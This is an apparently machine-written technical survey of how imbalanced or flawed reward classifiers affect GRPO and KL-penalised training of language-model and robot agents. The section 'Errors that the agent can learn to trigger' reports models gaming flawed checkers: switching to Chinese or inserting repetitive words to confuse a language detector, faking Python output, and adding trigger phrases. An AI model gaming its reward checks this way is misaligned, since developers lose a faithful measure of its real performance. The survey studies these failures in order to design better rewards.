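Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to keep the agent from losing other abilities. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It pulls the policy back while the reward pushes it forward, and training settles where the two balance. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the balance point satisfies

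log-odds of final s − log-odds of starting s = κ × (J/σ) × s(1 − s)

where s and σ on the right take their final values, and κ measures the strength of the reward update relative to the penalty. With κ = 10 and a starting success rate of 2%, a true reward would take the assistant to 68%. The informative classifier would take it to 36%, and the best classifier at d = 1 to 2.04%. Longer training would not close these gaps. At J = 0 the policy returns to where it started.

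Gupta and Joshi use this result to reconcile the "rate, not fate" claim with a less encouraging study, in which random label flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty. Part of the drop may have come from training without the usual limit on update size, because restoring the limit raised the noisy baseline by about six points.

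### Probability scores instead of labels

At d = 1, the classifier labels nearly every example negative, but it still gives a typical positive a higher probability of being positive (0.033) than a typical negative (0.012). Developers can use either these probabilities or the corresponding log-odds (−3.4 and −4.4) as rewards.

GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards. If seven failures scored exactly 0.012 and one success scored 0.033, their advantages would be −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. In practice, the failures' scores vary, and in a group with one success, the success gets the highest score 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random ranking. With the log-odds as the reward, the expected advantage gap in groups of eight is about 0.86, which is a third of the true reward's gap and nearly a thousand times the gap from the same classifier's hard labels.

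*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) turns reward-model scores into yes-or-no rewards so that it can correct for measured error rates. But the method assumes J is above zero, and a 50% threshold on a classifier like this one leaves J almost at zero.

Graded scores bring a new problem because they seldom tie. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since near misses then earn more than complete failures. In the running example, however, 85% of groups contain no success, and a true reward would leave those groups out of the update. With graded scores, GRPO scales up the differences among eight failures to the size of the difference between a success and a failure. Random differences average out over many groups, but if the classifier scores polite failures slightly higher, the agent learns to be polite.

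*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the trade-off by splitting each reward into true quality plus noise. When the replies are of similar quality, dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise as large as a real difference. Removing the division improved both the quality and variety of the replies with a learned reward model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

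Rescaling can greatly magnify a small difference in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a model that recommends lists of items and is rewarded by the share of people who named them. If only one list in a group matches anything, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the matched item or all 40 did. One run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps. A different model, with an added control on length, trained normally, so divergence is a risk of rescaling and not its usual result.

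### When small differences lose to the penalty

Methods that do not divide by the standard deviation keep the reward's scale, so a small spread in rewards produces a small update. In the group with scores of 0.033 and 0.012, Dr. GRPO gives the success an advantage of +0.018 and each failure −0.003. A true reward would give advantages of +0.875 and −0.125, about 49 times as large.

The KL penalty does not shrink along with the reward. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.1, a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would raise the assistant's success rate from 2% to 99.8%. If successes scored 0.033 and failures 0.012, the rate would rise only to 2.4%. Training to the optimum would therefore barely change the agent, even though the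 reward ranks every success above every failure. Using the classifier's log-odds as the reward would restore a difference of about 1 between typical successes and failures, so the choice of scale can matter as much as the classifier's ranking.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this competition in language-model agents in *RAGEN-2*. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by how much the reward varied between attempts, then compared the gradient from the task with the gradient from two regularisers, the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. The task gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the regularisers' gradient was about the same across the groups. For the prompts with the least variance, the update therefore came almost entirely from the regularisers and carried almost no information about the task.

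Wang and colleagues link this to a failure they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies in wording but hardly depends on the problem. The regularisers push the replies to every prompt in the same general direction, so an agent with a weak reward can change a lot during training without getting closer to the target behaviour. Performance improved across several tasks when they ranked prompts by the variance of their rewards and updated only on those with the highest variance.

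### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over replies that the current policy would give to a prompt. Their theorem puts a lower bound on the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

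time ≥ constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL weight, the maximum reply length and the network. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small. The new step in the proof shows that higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient stays small in a region around the starting policy and cannot grow quickly once training begins.

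In the running example, the variance of the true reward is 0.0196, about 34 times that of the probability scores (about 0.0006). The bound therefore rises by a factor of about 3.2. The bound is only a minimum, so the actual delay could be much longer. It applies to training that maximises the reward as given, without GRPO's rescaling.

Accuracy does not appear in the bound. Reward-model benchmarks usually define it as the share of reply pairs that a model ranks correctly, which does not measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each reply, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good reply a much higher reward than all the others, so its mistakes in ranking the rest hardly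 matter.

Their experiments used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against six substitutes. Five were ordinary learned rewards, and the sixth kept the true reward's ranking of replies but compressed the differences between their scores. All were normalised to a common scale.

| Reward | Reward variance | Pairs of the agent's replies ranked correctly |
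|---|---|---|
| Five learned rewards | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed differences | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the agent more slowly than less accurate learned rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the agent's own replies. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, but the compressed reward gives a cleaner comparison because it changes the spread of rewards without changing their ranking.

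High reward variance does not guarantee a good agent either. Among publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the best agents. Training on a learned reward can also outperform training on the true reward early on, then stall or decline as the agent exploits the learned reward's mistakes. Razin and colleagues show that variance also depends on the agent, since a reward model may separate one policy's replies well and give nearly equal scores to another's. A classifier that looks informative on a balanced test set can therefore give almost the same score to every reply from an agent that nearly always fails.

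### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

The J analysis assumes that every wrong reply is equally likely to be accepted. Random label flips meet this assumption, but a trained classifier gives the same reply the same score every time. Its mistakes depend on features of the replies, and the agent can learn to produce or avoid those features.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic and compare them with random ones. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimal numbers for 500 steps. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added one kind of error at a time:

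| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers near the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse |

At first, the checker that rejected English behaved much like the majority default. It rejected almost every correct answer, so J began close to zero. Both models still got past it, Qwen by learning to answer in Chinese and OLMo by learning to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. They could do this because the few correct answers the checker accepted shared a feature that the models could learn to produce. A classifier that accepts nothing gives an agent no such examples to learn from, and the replies accepted at d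 = 1 are so rare that an agent would seldom see one.

The "python" result is harder to explain with J. That checker accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 100%. Its J was therefore 100% minus the FPR, which can't be negative, and the two-class formula predicts improvement or, at worst, a stall. But accuracy finished at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker, according to the figures Gupta and Joshi compile. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output.

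Part of the analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests an explanation. When several kinds of reply earn the same reward, GRPO concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. They apply this to competing correct solutions, but it also applies to a wrong kind of reply that the checker always accepts. If the wrong kind starts out more common than the correct kind, GRPO can concentrate on it even though correct replies never earn less.

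That reading fits what Egashira and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment with many trigger phrases. The outcome depended on how common a phrase was at the start and on its conditional advantage, the average advantage that replies containing it would earn from a perfect checker. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. Common phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau, because the agent learned the phrase, collected full reward and had no more reward to gain by improving. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers faded away.

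The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the initial false positive rate fell but the agent ended up worse. It apparently learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

The contradiction-spotting assistant could change in a similar way. Suppose it occasionally ends a reply with "Just to check, is this what you meant?" without mentioning the contradiction, and the classifier scores such replies slightly higher. GRPO magnifies the difference, so the assistant asks this irritating question more often, until every reply contains it and gets a high score. The classifier has gone from rejecting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything, and J is close to zero in both cases. Measuring J only before training would miss this change,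 so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the agent's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

### Errors in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors to be easy to trigger. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a public set of 250 programming tasks. Each task had about three original tests, and some wrong programs passed them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on these tests in one set of runs and on about a hundred extra tests per task in another, with five random seeds and 400 steps for each. Zhang fixed the plan in advance, including the size of loss that would count as harmful.

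The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training but did little measurable harm. On new tasks, models trained on them scored 0.20 points lower than models trained on the stronger tests. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, well within the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow. It did not measurably grow in a longer experiment of 800 steps with two other models either, though the experiment could have missed a moderate increase for one of them.

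This partly agrees with the J account. The tests separated correct programs from wrong ones on average, so J was positive, and wrong programs did not take over. But the theory also predicts that wrong programs should die out, and in two of the three model families their share stayed flat. Zhang's data suggest that this happened because a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward cannot favour the correct one. In 12% to 14% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed them. An audit found that about half of the accepted programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong, while most of the others had failed because of faults in those tests or similar problems.

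The agent also had no single trick to learn. On the task with the most errors of this kind, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. That may explain why these systematic errors behaved so differently from the word "python". The study covers only small models and short runs, so a more capable agent might still find an exploitable pattern.

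The errors were also concentrated in certain tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On tasks with at least one such failure, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. Averaging J over all tasks would hide this difference.

If a reward classifier has learned to recognise clashing numbers but not clashing dates, its overall J may be well above zero even though its J on requests with clashing dates is zero. The assistant would then improve on numbers but learn nothing about dates.

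## Repairing the reward classifier

A classifier may default to "negative" because the low prior odds of a positive reduce its scores (its log-odds), because negatives dominate early training, or because it has seen too few positives. Most remedies address only some of these causes. The table shows what each remedy would do with the 10,000 labelled episodes, 200 of which are positive.

| Remedy | What developers do | What changes |
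|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Show each positive 49 times | Scores rise by 3.9, and the classifier learns the positives sooner |
| Undersampling | Keep 200 of the 9,800 negatives | Scores rise by 3.9, at the cost of 9,600 labels |
| Class weights | Multiply the loss on each positive by 49 | As for oversampling, without the copies |
| Shifted threshold | Accept replies above 2% instead of 50% | The verdicts change but the scores do not |
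| Recalibration | Subtract 3.9 from the scores after balanced training | Scores become real probabilities again |
| Active queries | Ask people to label selected new replies | The classifier gets new information |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Stop counting unlabelled replies as negatives | Fewer positives carry the wrong label |

### When weighting and threshold-shifting are the same correction

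Suppose a reply has a probability p of being positive, and developers multiply the loss on positives by w. If the classifier outputs p′ for such replies, its expected loss is

−[w × p × log p′ + (1 − p) × log(1 − p′)]

This is smallest when the odds of p′ are w times the odds of p. In log-odds,

weighted score = unweighted score + ln w

For w = 49, ln w is about 3.9, which cancels the −3.9 from the prior odds. A reply with no evidence either way now scores 0, a probability of 50%. Accepting replies whose weighted probability exceeds 50% is therefore the same as accepting those whose unweighted probability exceeds 2%, the base rate. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the general rule to a 2001 theorem by Elkan, which gives the class weight that makes one probability threshold equivalent to another.

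Repeating each positive 49 times produces the same total loss as a weight of 49. Keeping only one in every 49 negatives also balances the classes, but it leaves the classifier 200 examples of ordinary replies to learn from instead of 9,800.

The equivalence between weighting and moving the threshold assumes that training has found the best classifier. Earlier in training, a weight of 49 on the positives lets them push the scores up as hard as the negatives push them down. This keeps the classifier from beginning by lowering every score, which moving the threshold cannot do. Weighting does not help when a batch contains no positives, so small batches may also need a fixed number of examples from each class.

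Neither remedy helps a classifier that has memorised its 200 positive examples. Its loss on those examples is already close to zero, so it stays small even when multiplied by 49.

The correction also makes no difference if developers use the log-odds as the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so adding 3.9 to every score doesn't change the advantages. If the reward is the probability, the correction does matter, because it widens the gap between positives and negatives. At d = 1, an average positive goes from 0.033 to 0.622 and an average negative from 0.012 to 0.378. In the earlier example without GRPO's rescaling, where the penalty weight β was 0.1, the uncorrected probabilities raised the assistant's success rate from 2% to 2.4%, while the corrected ones would raise it to 19%.

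In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several strengths of oversampling on a model that scores the steps of solutions to mathematics problems with images. Errors were the rare class, at 21% of the step labels. The researchers used the model to pick the best of eight answers on the MathVista benchmark. Accuracy was 74.8% without oversampling, 75.2% when errors appeared two or five times as often, and 74.9% at ten times. Picking the best answer depends only on the ranking of the scores, and a constant shift does not change that ranking, so the formula predicts a small effect.

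### What a lower cut-off costs

With hard labels, the cut-off matters a great deal. The table below compares three cut-offs for the subtle case, d = 1. The last column gives the expected advantage gap in groups of eight at a success rate of 2%. A true reward would give a gap of 2.57.

| Cut-off on x | TPR | FPR | J | Share of rewarded episodes that are real positives | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
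| 4.39 (fewest errors) | 0.035% | 0.0006% | 0.0003 | 56% | 0.0009 |
| 2.10 (accepts 2% of episodes) | 13% | 1.8% | 0.12 | 13% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 (balanced classes) | 69% | 31% | 0.38 | 4% | 0.75 |

The balanced cut-off gives the highest possible J. Lowering the cut-off a little raises TPR more than FPR as long as the newly accepted replies are more common among positives than among negatives. They stop being more common among positives where the likelihood ratio is 1, which is the cut-off for balanced classes.

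This cut-off would raise the agent's learning speed from almost zero to about 29% of what it would be with a true reward. But the classifier would accept 138 of the 200 real positives and about 3,020 negatives, so only one in 23 rewarded episodes would show the target behaviour.

Random false positives would average out, because a good reply is still more than twice as likely as a bad one to earn the reward. But most groups without a success would now have mixed rewards, so the agent could learn whatever feature gets failures accepted, as it can with graded scores. Developers who lower the cut-off should read a sample of the accepted failures before training on them.

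A penalty for moving away from the starting policy would also cancel much of the gain. At the strength used earlier (κ = 10), training would settle at a success rate of 2.4%, compared with 2.04% before balancing.

Balancing helps less with obvious behaviours. At d = 4, it raises J only from 0.85 to 0.95, while the share of rewarded episodes that are real positives falls from 92% to 47%. In very large groups, it would reduce the advantage gap from 6.3 to 4.8, because the extra false positives raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

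The best cut-off is different when developers use the classifier to choose among many replies rather than to train the agent. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no reward model picks one reply from a large enough sample, the chance that the reply is good approaches the model's precision. False negatives only increase the number of replies needed. With the balanced cut-off, the assistant would give a good reply 4% of the time, however many replies it sampled. The strict cut-off would allow 56%, but it accepts only about one reply in 80,000.

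Developers who compare cut-offs by plain accuracy will choose the strictest of these three. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes a correction that keeps all the test data. It weights each of the P positives by 1/(2P) and each of the N negatives by 1/(2N), which gives the accuracy the classifier would have on a balanced test set. This accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J.

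### Recalibration and the blind-spot study

Balanced training inflates the scores, which matters when a decision depends on the actual probability. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, with agents trained in a simulator that left out part of the real world. A simulator without ambulances, for example, can't teach a car to pull over for one. They trained a classifier to flag these blind spots so that the agent could ask for help in those states. Because blind spots could be rare, they expected an uncorrected classifier to label every state safe.

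They set aside 30% of the data, oversampled blind spots in the rest until the classes were balanced, and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They then adjusted its threshold until the share of held-out states it flagged matched the share of blind spots in the training data. This thresholding rule also produces the middle row of the table above. It limits how often the agent asks for help, but it misses most of the positives when the classes overlap heavily.

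The experiments used two simple video games in place of the real world. In a version of *FlappyBird* where only serious mistakes counted as blind spots, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. When the classifier was trained on corrections of the agent's own mistakes, the agent scored −125 and asked for help in 14% of states. When the classifier was trained on an expert's demonstrations, followed by a review of the actions on which agent and expert differed, the agent asked in only 5% of states and scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert flew low where flying high was dangerous, so the demonstrations never covered the states where the agent got into trouble.

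Both classifiers used the same oversampling and recalibration, so the difference came from which states had labels. The study does not compare them with a classifier trained on the unbalanced data, so the effect of oversampling alone is unknown.

### Asking for labels where positives are likely

If people label 200 of the assistant's new replies at random, they will find about four positives. If they label the 200 highest-scoring replies out of 10,000, they will find about 27, even with the classifier at d = 1. This selection depends on the replies and not on their labels, so in principle it does not distort the posterior odds the way oversampling does. However, it finds only the kinds of positive that the classifier already partly recognises. If replies about clashing dates all score low, nobody will label them, so it makes sense to label some random replies as well.

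In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this kind of query to train a robot arm from camera images. They gave a classifier 80 images of success for each task and used its output as the reward. At fixed intervals, the system showed a person one of the images collected since the last query, the one the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the person answered yes or no. Each task took 25 to 75 queries and one to four hours of robot time.

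Singh and colleagues asked about the images most likely to show success, mainly to catch false positives. The robot learns to reach states that the classifier rates highly, so it will exploit any mistakes there. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, a common rule in active learning, worked poorly.

They also tested a method called VICE, which uses every state the robot visits as a negative example. These are the success rates over ten trials:

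| Reward | Pushing a mug | Draping a cloth | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without queries | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each cell covers only ten trials, but simulated tasks with five random seeds showed a similar pattern, and the combination did clearly better on the two harder tasks. The queries supplied new positives, and VICE supplied thousands of negatives that nobody had to label.

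### When one class is missing

Robot datasets often have the opposite imbalance, because people mostly record successful demonstrations. If a dataset contains no failures, reweighting the classes cannot help.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successful robot tasks into examples of failure. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was complete. They used a vision-language model to check the new labels, which ran from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and then trained reward models on the resulting data.

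Leaving out the manufactured failures raised the smaller model's average error on a human-checked benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45 points. On the part of the benchmark drawn from RoboArena, a dataset that already contained natural failures, the error hardly changed (0.81 with them, 0.80 without). The manufactured failures therefore helped where the training data had no natural ones.

A larger version of the model then provided the rewards for a real robot arm. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person gave the rewards, the success rates were 75% and 90%.

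Lee and colleagues also found that, in simulation, a learned progress score trained the robot much better than a learned yes-or-no reward. The contradiction labels could also be on a scale, with a middle grade for replies that express doubt about the request without naming the conflict.

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures: a person guiding the robot arm, the robot's own attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. They used each source to adapt Robometer, an existing reward model, and then trained a robot on three tasks with rewards that combined the model's progress estimates with a human success label. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and 60% to 73% with the adapted versions. In cup stacking, the original model gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved, and training on it lowered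 success from 45% to 5%.

Adding more failures did not always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward model about as much as five guided ones, but twenty made it worse than no adaptation. Simulated failures also stopped helping after about ten per task. Training ran longer when there was more data, so the longer training may have caused the harm rather than the extra failures.

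Offline tests predicted the result of reinforcement learning better in one study than in the other. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the robot's later success. Over 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 for their better measure, which could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues' reward models varied widely in quality, from an untrained model to checkpoints from different stages of training, whereas most of the other study's models were already reasonable. An offline test may be able to reject a broken reward model but not rank the good ones.

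For the contradiction-spotting assistant, developers could make positives by taking replies that ignored a conflict in the request and adding a sentence that points it out. They could make difficult negatives by keeping a reply that points out a conflict and removing the conflict from the request. Agrawal and colleagues warn that synthetic edits can leave superficial traces for a reward model to exploit, so the added sentences should vary in wording and position.

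### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

VICE treats all of the agent's attempts as negatives, so it mislabels successful attempts once the agent starts to succeed. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has the same problem. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses the classifier's output as the agent's reward. Once the agent behaves like the expert, the classifier can separate them only by irrelevant details such as the lighting, and it may give good behaviour a low reward.

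Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture instead. Let η be the share of the mixture that is really positive. If the classifier is trained to call everything in the mixture negative, its loss is η times the loss on positives plus (1 − η) times the loss on negatives. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) × loss on negatives = loss on the mixture − η × loss on known positives

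where every loss on the right treats the examples as negative. Developers can measure both terms on the right without a single negative label.

Suppose η is 10%, and a classifier accepts 12% of the unlabelled replies and 70% of the known positives. If each acceptance counts as a loss of 1, its false positive rate is (12% − 10% × 70%)/90%, or about 5.6%. But a large network can memorise the known positives. If it accepts all of them and only 8% of the unlabelled replies, the formula gives a false positive rate of −2.2%, which is impossible. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops training from pushing the estimate more than a small tolerance below zero.

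They tested the method on a simulated walker and a simulated robot arm. They used 50 expert demonstrations each for walking and lifting an object, and 200 for stacking blocks. All the methods learned to walk. On lifting, the new method came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL. On stacking, it did much better than GAIL without matching the expert. GAIL's classifier increasingly rejected expert demonstrations that it had not seen in training, while the new classifier kept accepting them.

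The method depends on a good value for η, the base rate of successes in the unlabelled data. In the lifting task, a low η made the classifier call everything a failure, and a high η made it call everything a success. Xu and Denil found the best value, 0.5, by trial and kept it fixed, although the real share of successes grows as the agent improves.

The known positives must also resemble the hidden ones. If all 200 known positives involve clashing numbers, the method will treat unlabelled replies about clashing dates as negatives.

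### Do pairwise comparisons escape the problem?

Many reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B by the difference between their scores, and the loss on a pair is

−log σ(score of preferred reply − score of other reply)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Adding a constant to both scores changes nothing, so the −3.9 from the prior odds has no counterpart here. Each pair also has exactly one winner and one loser. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) concludes that class imbalance is not a primary concern in standard models of this kind.

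Choosing pairs of replies at random can bring the imbalance back. If the assistant succeeds 2% of the time, both replies are failures in 96% of pairs, and only 3.9% of pairs contain one success and one failure. In the other pairs, people compare something else, such as tone or length.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding*, found this pattern in models that write an explanation and then a label, such as "positive" for a film review. On the seven tasks where they report the split, 75% to 95% of sampled pairs shared a label and differed only in the explanation. A reward model trained on these pairs learned mainly to judge explanations, even though the tests measured whether the label was right.

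As a remedy, they had GPT-4 write a confident explanation for a wrong label and paired it with a correct answer. Across five models and eight tasks, training with the new pairs beat ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback by 0.69% on average and supervised training alone by 1.54%. The improvement was small despite the severe imbalance, perhaps because the models had already learned the tasks from labelled examples.

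Agrawal and colleagues retrained Qwen-PRM-7B, the lenient step-scoring model described earlier, with ordinary classification and with the pairwise loss. Both versions used the same data, which had equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. Ordinary classification lowered the model's false positive rate from 69.3% to 67.3%, while the pairwise loss lowered it to 61.8%. Balancing the labels alone therefore did little to correct a model already trained on skewed ones.

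Their full method, PRISM, adds harder pairs by using a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, since even a true statement is a bad continuation if it comes too early. Training also moves from easy pairs to difficult ones. PRISM lowered the false positive rate to 47.1% and the true positive rate from 95.4% to 87.3%, which raised J from 0.26 to 0.40. On ProcessBench, a second test of step scoring, the F1 score barely changed on two of the four problem sets and fell by one to two points on the others.

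Using PRISM as the reward for GRPO raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 42.5%, compared with 31.2% using the original reward model. Of the scores on the other five benchmarks, two improved, two got slightly worse and one stayed at zero. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer false positives, but J also rose, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

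Pairwise scores also have no natural zero. A model trained only on comparisons can rank eight replies that all ignore the contradiction, but its scores don't show that none of them is acceptable. One solution is to let people reject every reply, which *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* calls an outside option. This makes imbalance possible again, because people may choose the option very often or very rarely. Resampling to even out the choices would bias the scale and offset of the reward, so zero would no longer mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies.

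## When the reward is true but success is rare

Suppose people now judge all the assistant's replies correctly, so the reward contains no errors. The assistant still points out the contradiction in only 2% of its replies. Most groups of eight replies then contain only failures, which all get a reward of 0, so these groups add nothing to the GRPO update.

### How many groups carry no signal

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a zero-variance group, in which every attempt receives the same reward, is the sum:

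p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |

When the success rate p is small, a group of G attempts has a chance of about G × p of getting mixed rewards, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With groups of eight, the developers would have to generate about seven groups for each useful one at a success rate of 2%, and about 125 at 0.1%.

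GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, but not large enough to offset how rarely successes occur. In Bay and Yearick's formula, a group of G samples with one success contributes √(G − 1)/G times the difference between the success's gradient term and the failures' average gradient term. Such a group occurs with probability of about G × p when the success rate p is small, so the expected update is about p × √(G − 1) times that difference. If success becomes 20 times rarer, the expected update becomes about 20 times smaller. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the signal shrinks in proportion to p for any group size.

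Some real agents start with success rates this low. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a language model learned to control a robot. Before training, it succeeded in about 2% of episodes on three of the four task suites in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and in 0.4% on the fourth, which has longer tasks.

An average success rate also doesn't show how many prompts the assistant always fails. Suppose it succeeds 20% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Its average is still 2%, but only 8% of groups have mixed rewards instead of 15%, and nine-tenths of the prompts contribute nothing. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when prompts differ in difficulty, zero-variance groups are at least as common as the average success rate implies. The paper's experiments trained Qwen3.5-9B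 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in groups of four. At an average accuracy of 25%, the formula predicts that 32% of groups will have zero variance. In one logged run, 69% did, with 55% of groups all wrong and 14% all right.

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO throughout training. At each checkpoint, they divided both test scores by the higher of the two. This relative score had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of prompts on which every attempt failed. That does not prove that such prompts worsen performance, because a better agent also fails completely on fewer prompts. The wasted computation is easier to establish, since more than 35% of prompts in their training runs produced only failures.

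### A lone success may be a lucky guess

When one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the formula gives the same 3.9 to a success that came from guessing. They split the success rate into two parts:

success rate = r + (1 − r) × g

Here r is the probability that the agent reasons its way to the answer, and g is the probability that it still gets the answer right when it doesn't. On a question with four options, g is about 25%. If r is 10%, the success rate is 32.5%, and fewer than a third of the successes come from reasoning.

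Guessing is less likely to succeed when the answer is open-ended, but even a small g matters when the success rate is low. Suppose the assistant notices the contradiction in 1% of its replies. In 1% of the rest, it picks two requirements more or less at random and happens to name the right pair. The success rate is then about 2%, and half the successes come from luck.

Over many groups, training should still favour reasoning over guessing. Guesses succeed less often than the average reply, so their expected advantage is negative, while replies that find the contradiction have a large positive one. But with few successes in each batch, the updates are noisy, and a handful of lucky guesses can provide most of the learning signal in a given step.

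Wang and colleagues' remedy, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage, no matter how rare it is, and scales the advantages of failures so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on eight benchmarks. On the four with a small set of possible answers, average accuracy was 43.1% with SignBalance and 38.5% with GRPO. On the four with open answers, it was 30.1% with SignBalance and 30.0% with GRPO. This fits the guessing explanation, but DAPO, which keeps GRPO's large advantages for rare successes, reached 42.8% on the first four, so the gain may have other causes.

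### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

An agent can receive mixed rewards and still fail to learn some kinds of success. Suppose a request contains two contradictions, an obvious one about length and a subtle one about dates, and the assistant succeeds if it points out either. It succeeds in 20% of its replies, but only 1% of all replies mention the dates. Most groups with mixed rewards will then contain replies that point out the length contradiction but none that mention the dates.

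Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group has mixed rewards but misses the rare kind of success:

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

where μ is the overall success rate and τ is the probability of the rare kind. The first term is the chance that no attempt is of the rare kind. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt is a common success or every attempt is a failure. With μ = 20% and τ = 1%, the result is 30% for groups of two, 75% for eight, 82% for 16, 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. Very small groups seldom have mixed rewards, and very large ones usually include the rare kind, so the risk is greatest in between, at the sizes developers commonly use.

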